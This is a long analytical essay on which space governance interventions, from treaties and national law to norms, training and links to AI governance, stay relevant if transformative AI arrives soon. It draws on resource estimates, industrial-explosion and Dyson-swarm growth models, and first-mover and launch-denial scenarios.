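# Which space governance interventions stay relevant under short AI timelines

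## What space governance covers and why AI timelines matter to it

Space governance is the set of treaties, national laws, technical rules and informal norms that regulate what states and companies do beyond Earth. Most of the daily work concerns orbits near Earth. Regulators try to limit debris, because one collision can scatter fragments that threaten other satellites for years. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates radio frequencies so that satellites do not interfere with one another's signals. Diplomats negotiate over weapons that can disable satellites, including those that governments rely on for early warning of missile launches. By mid-2025 more than 10,000 satellites were operating in low Earth orbit, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Regulation has not kept pace with this growth, and the Stimson Center,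 a Washington think tank, likens the situation to the Wild West, with many risk-taking entrepreneurs and few binding rules.

A different and much less studied question is who gets space resources, meaning the materials, sunlight and usable locations beyond Earth, from lunar ice to other star systems. An allocation decision is anything that settles who gets large amounts of these resources. It could be an agreement, a ruling or a physical seizure, such as a fleet of mining robots arriving first and staying. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, and that fewer than five research it with the very long run in mind.

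### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law. More than a hundred states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Written during the Cold War, the treaty bans its parties from putting nuclear weapons into orbit (Article IV). Articles I, II and VI matter most for resources.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty allows every state to explore and use outer space on equal terms, and to go to any part of any celestial body, without asking other states for permission or paying them a fee. It also requires that this use be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but the treaty creates no fund, no quota and no office to work out what each country's benefit should be.

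Under the non-appropriation principle in Article II, no nation may claim outer space or a celestial body as its own, whether by declaring sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". Neither an American flag nor a permanent American base on the Moon would therefore give the United States title to the ground under it.

Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for what its private firms do in space, as it does for its own agencies, and it must authorise and continually supervise them. If a firm from Luxembourg mines an asteroid, Luxembourg answers for it to every other party to the treaty. In practice, the treaty applies to companies through national licensing offices.

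The words "resources", "mining" and "extraction" appear nowhere in the treaty. Suppose a company melts ice from a lunar crater and sells the water to make rocket fuel. Article I seems to permit the activity, and Article II prevents the company's government from owning the crater, but neither settles who owns the water. Article VIII preserves ownership of objects that people launch into space, which covers the company's tank but not the water in it. States still dispute whether taking material in this way counts as appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to set rules for natural resources, but the biggest space powers did not join it. Several countries, beginning with the United States in 2015, have since granted their companies property rights in what they extract.

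The treaty's rules also don't change with the scale of an activity, which is possibly a more serious gap. The same few sentences apply to taking a bag of Moon rocks and to dismantling a planet. The philosopher Will MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the drafters wrote repeatedly of "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the Moon mattered most, when the other bodies of the solar system hold vastly more resources. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) He adds that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. States can also leave the treaty fairly easily, because under Article XVI a withdrawal takes effect one year after written notice.

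### How much there is to divide

The Sun radiates about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ reach Earth, according to UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. Earth therefore receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and nearly all the rest reaches nothing that could use it.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human energy production is roughly 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. On that figure, the Sun's total output is about 22 trillion times what humanity now produces. A country that collected one millionth of that output would have some 22 million times the energy the whole world produces today.

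Almost all the matter that people could eventually reach lies outside the solar system. Forethought estimates that there are about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each, or 10²¹ stars in total. Gott, Jurić and colleagues (2003), in *A Map of the Universe*, had earlier reached a similar figure by calculating how far a light signal sent today could ever travel, given that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch. The signal would pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is an upper limit because spacecraft are slower than light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that people can still influence the "affectable universe".

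Quantities this large could change who holds power on Earth. Forethought compares this with the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. Russia remains powerful today largely because of that land. A country or company with a brief technological lead could do something similar by claiming unowned asteroids and sunlight. It could outgrow all others without attacking them, until it had a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on them.

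The concern about other star systems is that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this could happen if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer. How the systems were first divided would then matter enormously. First come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when the launches began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Either would produce lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse. Much of this argument depends on the premise about defence, which is a conjecture about technology that does not exist. The worry about the solar system does not depend on that premise, because it rests on the advantage of an early lead.

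### Where AI comes in

The case for treating space governance as urgent depends on AI, because present technology alone does not make it urgent. Launch costs have fallen from roughly $50,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours, but there is still almost no industry beyond Earth orbit.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People with short timelines believe it will arrive within about ten years, while others expect it decades later. Some analysts prefer to plan for several dates at once. For example, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares arrival in 2027, 2035 and 2045.

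An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that begins once AI does the work of AI researchers. Human researchers are scarce and slow to train, but a company can copy a capable AI system as many times as its computers allow. The copies improve the next system, which is then a better researcher. As Forethought explains, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort yields at least a doubling in the software's performance, many times in a row. If the yield is lower, progress surges and then levels off. MacAskill and Moorhouse judged a self-sustaining loop about as likely as not. AI already does part of this work. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

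An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, notes that a firm can buy more machines but nobody can manufacture more workers to run them. Rich economies therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the labour, owners could put far more of the output into new capacity, including new robots. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

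AI timelines matter to space governance because an economy that grows in this way eventually uses up the sunlight and room on Earth, and by then its owners have the robots to look for more in space. MacAskill estimates in *How to Make the Future Better* that an agreement to leave unclaimed space resources alone for now would lower the ceiling of an industrial explosion by about nine orders of magnitude. That figure is the two-billion-to-one sunlight ratio given earlier, rounded down.

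### Five interventions and the pace they assume

People who want space resources to be shared out well have five main ways to work towards it.

- Diplomats can seek shared rules through UN consensus negotiation, chiefly in the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where a single objecting member can block a text.
- Legislators can write national law that sets the terms on which their own country's companies may take and keep space resources.
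- Governments, companies and campaigners can strengthen standing norms, the rules of conduct that states or companies already accept, whether or not those rules are legally binding.
- Universities and funders can produce trained people, so that officials and lawyers who understand the problem are in post when an allocation decision comes.
- Advocates can build direct links to AI governance, so that space resources feature in the rules and agreements covering whoever develops the most powerful AI.

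The first four come from ordinary space policy, and most people who work on them have in mind a space economy that grows over many decades. Morgan Stanley, in a forecast cited by the 80,000 Hours guide, expected the private space industry to roughly triple, from a little over $300 billion when the guide was written to more than $1 trillion by 2040. An economy that doubled every year would triple in about nineteen months. The UN's working group on space resources is, in the guide's words, "slow moving", which is tolerable if large-scale mining is half a century away.

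80,000 Hours also describes how early rules might have lasting influence if settlement were gradual. Its model is the US Constitution, which has shaped the country while the population grew more than a hundredfold. A founding document for space could work the same way, with generations of settlers and courts to interpret it and get used to it. The guide also considers a much faster scenario, in which self-replicating probes leave within a short period and settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. In that case, there would be no generations of courts to interpret the rules, and the rules that mattered would be those the senders had adopted by launch.

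MacAskill thinks proposals for governing rapid expansion might prove popular if the relevant parties discussed them seriously. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests that they don't, presumably because they regard very rapid expansion as "vanishingly unlikely within 10–30 years". He offers no survey of space lawyers or diplomats to support this, but it would explain why so little existing work specifies what should happen if rapid expansion comes early.

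The value of each intervention therefore depends a good deal on its lead time, the time between starting it and its having an effect that others must take into account. A treaty effort that needs twenty years is no use for an allocation decision made in twelve. The arrival of transformative AI could also override work that was already complete, so finishing early is not enough. Forethought's example, from outside space policy, is that outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. The same applies to a programme to train young space lawyers.

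Forethought accepts that later AI could solve some of the problems an intelligence explosion creates, but it considers agreements to share power feasible only if work on them begins beforehand. A country that doesn't yet know whether it will be ahead has a reason to promise to share, as insurance against falling behind, but it has much less to gain from signing once it has the robots and the lead. This is a reason not to leave all the rules for far more capable AI systems to draft later.

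## How soon space resources could be divided after transformative AI

The timing of a decision to allocate space resources depends on when transformative AI arrives and how long afterward the decision is made. Many people have forecast the arrival, but far fewer have tried to estimate the delay, and their estimates come mostly from physics and simple growth models.

### When transformative AI might arrive

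OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It may miss this target, and an automated researcher would not yet be transformative AI. It could set off an intelligence explosion, but the economy would change on the scale of the industrial revolution only once the results were in use in factories, hospitals and power stations.

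*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before several months of rapid progress.

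The 2028 and 2050 estimates differ partly because they are for different milestones. AI could take over AI research while still doing worse than a good human at tasks such as family mediation. An intelligence explosion might then be under way before the institute's milestone is met.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, both steps of the timetable will take longer, because a space industry needs licences, investors, insurers and launch sites as well as capable machines.

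Most of these views are compatible with transformative AI arriving between 2030 and 2050, but which interventions look worthwhile depends heavily on how likely each date is.

### From capable AI to fast industrial growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought expect technology to speed up before industry does. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, and AI research effort could grow many times faster once AI systems match human researchers. They calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold. After allowing for the experiments and laboratory equipment that thinking can't replace, they still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. They accept that the extra research might take a few years to produce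 working technology.

Industrial growth would also start gradually. AI could design the first capable robots and direct the workers, but people would have to build them. Robots would then get cheaper as production grew. The price of solar panels has fallen by around 20% with every doubling of cumulative capacity. If humanoid robots followed the same curve, increasing production from roughly 10,000 a year in early 2025 to a billion a year would cut their cost by about 97.5%.

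Forethought offers two rough calculations of how fast automated production could grow after that. The first assumes that automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and that their owners put three-quarters of them to that work, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. The second assumes that a $100,000 robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and works five times as many hours. After running costs, the robot pays for itself in under six months, so owners who reinvested everything could double their robots twice a year.

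MacAskill and Moorhouse think peak growth could be faster still, citing fruit flies, which can double their biomass in less than a week. They acknowledge that factories, unlike flies, need planning permission. The comparison shows that physics allows a complicated machine to copy itself quickly, but nobody has designed a factory that can.

### Forty-four doublings

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 1.9 × 10¹³ times as much, so humanity's power use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. Power use would match all the sunlight that falls on Earth after about 13 doublings.

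| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Matches all sunlight reaching Earth | Matches the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | Forethought's self-copying factories | 33 years | 110 years |
| 1 year | Binder's fully automated economy | 13 years | 44 years |
| 6 months | Forethought's robots that repay their cost | 6.5 years | 22 years |
| 1 month | Illustration of very fast growth | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |

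These periods are measured from the start of the growth, so they exclude the slow early years of robot-building. The table is also based on a fixed doubling time and power use that rises in proportion to output, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. Growth would probably start slower than its average, speed up as robots improved, and slow again whenever something ran short.

Industry would have good reasons to leave Earth well before the thirteenth doubling. Forethought calculates that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would raise energy use a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. At today's rates of use, the panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known reserves, discovered resources and estimated undiscovered deposits together hold about 6.6 billion tonnes, so miners would have to work much poorer rock or engineers would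 have to find substitutes.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. If fusion plants on Earth generated half as much power as the planet receives in sunlight, their waste heat alone would warm it by about 25°C. A growing economy would therefore run into limits on Earth that don't apply in space at some point between its seventh and twelfth doublings. If the economy doubled every year, that window would last five years, which is shorter than many treaty negotiations.

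### Dismantling Mercury

The best-known model of what comes next is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They examined whether a single civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, which would require a very large power source. They chose a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The material would come from Mercury, which is rich in metal and already close to the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at the planet's distance from the Sun, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

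Solar collectors power machines that launch rock off the planet, and factories turn the rock into more collectors, which send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, half of the material is usable, and turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years. Under these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and they remove most of the mass in the last four years.

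Armstrong and Sandberg don't state the growth per five-year cycle, but it can be calculated from their numbers. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of that is 3,000 watts, of which a tenth, or 300 watts, goes to lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so each square metre of collector can lift around 5,300 kilograms in five years. Half of that material is usable, enough for about 670 square metres of new collector. The swarm grows several hundredfold each cycle, and about six cycles take it from one square kilometre to a complete sphere. On average, its area doubles roughly every seven months.

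Stone (2025), in *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*, uses the model to argue that one country or company could take control of the Sun's energy. In a comment below the essay, Stone calls the five-year construction time "essentially the doubling time" and extremely conservative. It is conservative, but it is the delay between one generation of collectors and the next, not the doubling time. Each generation is several hundred times larger than the last. If the swarm only doubled every five years, it would need about 55 doublings, which would take some 275 years.

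A shorter delay still helps a great deal. If it took one year to turn rock into collectors, each cycle would multiply the area by about 135 and the whole swarm would take around eight years. Errors in other assumptions matter less. Halving the collectors' efficiency adds only three or four years, because the loss is small compared with the growth in each cycle. Armstrong (2018) made the same point in a talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, arguing that the details hardly matter once the loop is closed, and that Mercury can't be taken apart in a reasonable time without a closed loop. He called the published schedule unrealistic and expected the work to take 15 years or less.

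In forum comments, Stone also argues that five years is too long for advanced robots, and that the model doesn't account for refining materials and building infrastructure. Correcting the first would shorten the schedule, while correcting the second would lengthen it. Stone thinks it unlikely that anyone will dismantle Mercury and expects builders to use asteroids instead. After reworking the model with different materials, orbits and construction times, Stone estimates that a full swarm would take more than 20 years and less than 60. This is weak evidence, because the reworked model is unpublished and Stone describes the range as a subjective opinion.

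### What could slow construction down

Heat is a serious problem for the Mercury plan, and the blogger thequantummilkman criticizes the model for it in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. By the paper's own figures, pulling Mercury apart against its gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and doing nearly all of that in four years takes about 1.4 × 10²² watts on average. If just 1% of this leaked into the ground as heat, the surface would have to reach about 2,400 kelvin to radiate it away, which is hot enough to melt iron and presumably the machinery too. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling the core, but their schedule doesn't account for them.

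Asteroids avoid most of this. They have hardly any gravity to overcome, and many small bodies have far more surface to lose heat from than one large one. Armstrong also expected builders to use large asteroids if better materials allowed much thinner collectors. However, cargo coasting from the main asteroid belt to Earth's distance from the Sun takes more than a year to arrive. Stone imagines robots turning asteroid rock into collectors within days or weeks, but travel time would still delay each cycle unless the builders found enough suitable asteroids nearby.

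Rare ingredients could also run short. Stone suggests the bottleneck might be a material for onboard computers, or the argon that some spacecraft engines use as propellant. A loop that makes 99% of a collector from local rock would still need the last 1% shipped from Earth, and those shipments would also have to grow several hundredfold every cycle.

The biggest uncertainty is probably how long it would take to get industry in space started. Nobody has built a factory in space that can copy itself, or even one that refines asteroid metal at scale. A commenter on Stone's essay compared the gap between today's research papers and a self-replicating space factory to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Armstrong guessed in 2018 that the whole world, working together, could put the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury in about 15 years. AI that compressed a century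 of technology into a decade would shorten that, but nobody knows by how much.

### Seizure and agreement have different dates

All these figures are for when the physical work could happen. Governments can allocate resources much earlier, because they can divide what they haven't yet reached. The Outer Space Treaty barred national claims to the Moon in 1967, two years before anyone stood there. In 1494 Spain and Portugal split the lands beyond Europe along a line in the Atlantic, although neither had seen most of those lands. England and France had not agreed to the line and later colonised North America regardless.

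Governments could agree on how to divide space resources before the robots needed to exploit them exist. They would first have to take rapid expansion seriously, which could happen soon after transformative AI arrives or even before. They would also have to reach the agreement while every important party still needs the others' consent. Forethought argues that robust agreements made far enough ahead could turn a race for resources into something closer to trade. It adds that if a country's grab for resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to stop it while they still could.

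The outcome of a physical seizure might also be decided long before the seizure is complete. Stone estimates that whoever starts the construction loop has about 80 times the original collector area after four years and about 150 times after five. If the first mover spent $500 million to start, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, assuming anyone could build and launch that much hardware in time. The first mover's swarm would still be tiny compared with the Sun at that point.

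Another commenter doubted that such a gap would open, because any country able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth. It would already be racing its rivals there, and none of them would stay out of that race for a whole year. Stone replied that a country trailing on Earth might put its effort into space instead and overtake the leader from there. That seems possible, but the country would need to have a large space industry already, or be willing to spend on one when its rivals would not.

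Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030, people take three years to build the first robots, and power use then doubles every year. Industry would start to have reason to expand into space around 2040 and would reach the limit set by Earth's sunlight in about 2046. With monthly doublings, both would happen in 2033 or 2034. If transformative AI came in 2050 instead, each of these dates would be twenty years later. The three-year delay is a guess. Stone, who also thinks the timing depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives, thinks construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060. An agreement on dividing space resources could come in any year from now on.

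### Who could seize space resources

Stone describes a competition in up to three stages. The first is for control of Earth, which a country or company might win with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, the rivals compete for the Sun's energy, and if there is still no winner, for the rest of the galaxy. Stone thinks the first two stages matter most and regards reaching the third as a failure, since rivals would carry their conflicts to other stars.

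The third stage would follow soon after the second. Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every reachable galaxy. A country that owned a complete swarm could send them all before a rival had built much.

In this scheme, space governance matters only if the first stage ends without AI or a small group taking over and without humanity dying out. One commenter thought little would remain to be decided in the second stage, because growth on Earth alone could produce a decisive advantage. The thirteen doublings available on Earth are a roughly 8,000-fold expansion, which is enough for a leader to get far ahead.

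Whether the leader pulls away depends on whether growth rates keep rising. If two economies both double every year and one starts a year ahead, it stays twice as large, but if growth keeps accelerating, the ratio widens. In a simple example from Forethought, a leader one step ahead on an accelerating curve goes from about 20 times its rival's size to about 150 times in one further step. Stone is open to the idea that the second stage hardly matters but isn't convinced, and nobody has good evidence either way.

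Secrecy might help a first mover in space. Solar collectors would be so thin that Earth's telescopes could hardly see them edge-on, and a builder could work on the far side of the Sun or pass the project off as asteroid mining. Stone estimates about a 20% chance that secrecy would work, and then only briefly. Building closer to the Sun might give a more lasting advantage, because inner collectors would shade those further out. This would push competitors to build further inward until their collectors overheated.

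The United States is the obvious candidate at present. In a November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is in service. They also consider how early arrivals in space could extend their lead by having more chances to learn from failures and by using material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Such a lead would also strengthen the US position in any bargain with China.

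China could still overtake the United States in annual launches. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* puts the chance of this at about 20% by 2030, and higher by 2034 if American trends stall. However, launch counts understate the American lead because American rockets tend to carry more satellites each.

It is also debatable whether the American government or SpaceX holds the lead. According to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026), SpaceX's own Starlink satellites took up 54% of its Falcon 9 missions in 2020 and about 79% in the first seven months of 2026. At least seven spacecraft companies cannot get a place on the rocket until 2028 or 2029. The economist Terzi, in an article from the University of Cambridge (2026), compares SpaceX with the East India Company, which ran parts of India for a century before the British state took over.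 In 2025, after Donald Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts, Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. If space resources are allocated by seizure, a company could therefore decide the allocation, at least at first.

### Whether a first mover could keep others out

A lead in launches would be worth far more if whoever held it could stop everyone else from leaving Earth. In the most discussed method, a country could establish itself beyond Earth and then fill the orbits behind it with debris. Moorhouse examines this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note.

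The danger to a rocket depends on how many debris fragments there are, how large and fast the rocket is, and how long it spends among them. Satellites stay in the crowded zone for years, but an outbound rocket crosses it in about eight minutes. Moorhouse estimates that one launch in two million would currently suffer a crippling collision. Even if a runaway chain reaction of satellite collisions made the crossing 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78% of rockets would get through, so a space programme would have to launch around 28% more to deliver the same cargo.

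Blocking access to space completely would take about a million tonnes of debris, broken into the most harmful sizes and spread across the worst altitudes. Everything now in orbit totals nearly 15,000 tonnes. Other countries would notice someone launching the rest and could add shielding to their rockets. Discussing the shorter version, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse said deliberate debris had first looked like a very big strategic issue but now looked like much less of one.

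He is more worried about other methods. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* points out that armed forces very likely already study how to destroy nuclear missiles during their first minutes of flight. A weapon that can do this can presumably also hit a rocket bound for an asteroid. The American missile-defence programme Golden Dome includes plans for space-based interceptors, and Parrack and Davidson discuss on the Forethought podcast whether the United States could use its lead to lock rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, so an attempt to close off space would probably begin with a fight on Earth. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do that but refrain from using it.

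## What an intervention needs in order to outlast the arrival of AI

A treaty, law or training programme that starts today may have to keep its influence for ten or twenty years, through very fast technological change, before anyone divides space resources on a large scale. Many sensible projects would fail before then.

### Four conditions

An intervention matters only if it meets all of these conditions:

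1. People finish it before the allocation decision.
2. It is still in force after the upheaval that transformative AI brings.
3. It reaches the actor who decides, which could be a government, a company or a few people inside either.
4. It changes the outcome from what would have happened anyway.

A treaty that reserves part of the asteroid belt for countries without space programmes could make no difference, for any of four reasons. Diplomats might still be arguing over definitions when the first mining robots leave. They might finish in 2032, only for the biggest signatories to withdraw in 2036. The treaty might stay in force but bind only governments, while a company with its own rockets decides who gets what. Or the leading country might have shared the asteroids without any treaty.

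The expected effect is the product of three probabilities and the size of the change:

E = P(F) × P(S | F) × P(R | F and S) × Δ

F means that people finish the intervention in time, S means that it stays in force, and R means that it reaches the decider. The vertical bar means "given that". Δ is how much better the allocation is than it would have been without the intervention, averaged over the cases where F, S and R all hold. Because the terms multiply, a single very low probability makes the effect small.

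Each probability depends on the conditions before it, so it would be a mistake to multiply the general rate at which treaties succeed by the general rate at which they last. If the United States and China both sign a space treaty by 2035, they are probably on fairly good terms, which makes the treaty more likely to survive than the average treaty proposed today. But negotiators might also finish early because they dropped every clause that would burden a major power, leaving a treaty that survives easily and has a Δ close to zero.

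Δ can also be negative, in which case an intervention that is more likely to last does more expected harm. An agreement that only cautious countries obey could hand the resources to everyone else, and Forethought warns that an industrial explosion might reward whoever is most willing to grab them. Campaigners could make a race more likely by drawing attention to how valuable the resources are. In the comments on *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*, Stone gives this kind of worry as one reason for not publishing the reworked model of a Dyson swarm, which might show that swarms are easier to build than people thought. National laws can also entrench bad rules, as a later section discusses.

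The formula treats each condition as either met or not met, although part of a treaty might survive. It also assigns no value to failed efforts, although later negotiators might use an abandoned draft.

The test resembles an older framework that rates actions by their significance, persistence and contingency. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* explains it with the example of Oslo, which could spend the same money on flu vaccines for its citizens or on snow sculptures. Both would matter for only one winter, but the vaccines would matter more, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures would have more persistence than snow ones. Contingency depends on whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Unlike that framework, the test includes a deadline and a particular decision-maker, and a lot of space policy work could fail on those two points.

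### The washout objection

Washout occurs when later events override an early effort's influence. 80,000 Hours lists it first among the arguments against working on space governance, and says it is unsure how long early efforts would last. It thinks washout is more likely the further away serious space settlement is, and that transformative AI could make washout especially likely because the political order might change.

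Transformative AI will probably come before large-scale space settlement on any timeline, because such settlement seems to need the automated engineering that AI would provide. An early intervention therefore has to survive the arrival of AI, whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. Short timelines only shorten the wait before then, during which elections, wars or changes of fashion could undo the work. If such events had a 3% chance of undoing it each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 40% chance of lasting thirty. The arrival of AI would then be a further and probably larger risk.

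Philosophers have developed a more general version of this worry. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses two simple models to test whether anyone can make a predictable difference to the very distant future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes a threat from "exogenous nullifying events", outside events that wipe out the difference an action made. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that effects more than a billion years away should have no influence on our decisions because we aren't justified in believing that anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive effect that far ahead.

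Space governance doesn't have to meet such a demanding standard. In Forethought's work on path-dependence, MacAskill responds to washout by looking for effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. A treaty about star systems could have such effects even if it lasted only until governments had divided them, assuming, as before, that star systems are easy to defend. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill adds that the first division would strongly shape the final one even if owners later traded star systems or gave them away. If attackers have the advantage, the division might not last, and Δ would be much smaller.

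### Whether superintelligence makes present work obsolete

In a 2022 online discussion of the 80,000 Hours guide, a reader argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could make present work on space pointless. Suppose a self-sustaining settlement on Mars would take 80 years to build without superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives in 60. If the AI turns against people, the settlement effort is lost along with everything else. If it does what people want, it might surpass those 60 years of progress in five. A health charity would at least have given its patients decades of extra life in the meantime, but most work on the far future of space helps nobody until the settlement exists.

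Another reader objected that this reasoning would count against every cause except AI itself. Moorhouse accepted much of the reasoning. He agreed that space will probably matter a lot this century only if transformative AI arrives, and that speeding up space technology therefore has little value. He was also much less enthusiastic about long-term space governance than about making AI safe. But he thought the chance of lasting influence was "not quite zero". If people concluded before AI arrived that nobody should begin settling space straight away, he saw some chance that this conclusion would still make a difference afterwards. He argued that anyone certain it wouldn't should be equally sceptical of all attempts to improve government or change people's values before AI arrives.

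"Not quite zero" is a weak defence, since work with a very small chance of mattering could still be a poor use of anyone's time. The critic's distinction between knowing what to do and wanting to do it is more useful. A superintelligence could probably work out within days how to build a settlement or run a fair auction of asteroids, so early research on those questions would become obsolete, but it couldn't necessarily make a president want a fair auction. The critic accepted that getting powerful people to care about others might require some preparation. On this view, promises, laws and habits are more likely to last than designs for settlements or auctions.

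Stone's "3 Stages" essay takes a similar approach. Nobody yet knows what values a galactic civilisation should have, so Stone proposes preventing any one actor from taking control before people have had time to decide. Stone considers this fairly robust to washout because it doesn't require policies that last for billions of years. The work would be unnecessary, though, if everyone followed the advice of a benevolent superintelligence.

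### What the world after AI would inherit

Stone made a stronger case for persistence in a later exchange with a different critic, below *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The critic had argued that early space governance is pointless if AI ends in disaster and unnecessary if it ends in utopia. Stone replied that many outcomes lie in between. AI might obey only its owners, or several rival countries might each control their own AI. Leaders might distrust AI's advice, or the law might keep it out of government.

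In cases like these, Stone expects three things to carry over:

- Physical holdings, such as asteroids, fuel depots, sites at the lunar poles and launch capacity, would stay with whichever states and companies had them.
- Governments would use AI within whatever institutions for cooperation already existed.
- Early military systems, such as sensors and interceptors in orbit, would be hard for rivals to displace.

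Superintelligence couldn't get every government to coordinate instantly, so early positions might decide who benefited most from the technology that followed.

The critic replied that this argument proves too much, because if holdings in space persist, then presumably so do dictatorships, armies, class differences and existing companies' market positions. The critic thought it unrealistic to solve all those problems in the ten years or so before AI arrives. If AI would really make the world's faults permanent, people should work on that danger directly instead of hurrying to perfect one field after another. The critic also found it hard to picture an AI that was vastly superhuman at science but not at law or diplomacy.

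Uneven AI abilities are more plausible than the critic suggests. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) notes that AI's judgement in philosophy and strategy already lags behind skills that are easier to train, partly because developers have few reliable answers to check it against. AI could plausibly design a robot to mine asteroids before people trust it to decide who gets them.

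The comparison with other fields is a better objection. It shows that people in many fields have reason to prepare, and that we need a further reason to focus on space, but it doesn't show that early positions in space would fade. The best reason is probably that most resources in space have no owner. Governments could agree on a fair division of asteroids before anyone owns one, whereas a fairer division of farmland would mean taking land from somebody.

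Stone's point about physical holdings also depends on how much industry exists in space when AI arrives. If transformative AI comes in 2030, what carries over will be mostly rockets, satellites, launch sites and a few legal texts, because nobody will have had time to build large mines. If it comes in 2060, whole industries might be in place. Stone accepts this and concludes that early work on space governance matters more if AI takes longer.

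### Treaties and an actor with a decisive advantage

Treaties work partly because other countries can respond to a violation by retaliating, cutting off trade or refusing future agreements. An actor with a decisive advantage could ignore these responses. It could also leave the Outer Space Treaty without breaking it, by giving a year's notice.

A questioner more recently raised this objection with Moorhouse, along with the worry that states and companies would override agreements they had signed. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding treaties to hold. In his view, the main case for working on space doesn't depend on them, and some useful policies don't require treaties. This is a large concession from someone who still works on the subject, and it counts heavily against any plan that consists only of getting an agreement signed.

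The objection is weaker before anyone has a decisive advantage, when other countries could still respond to a breach. But they would have to notice the grab for resources in time and be willing to risk a confrontation over, say, a fleet of mining robots that hasn't harmed anyone.

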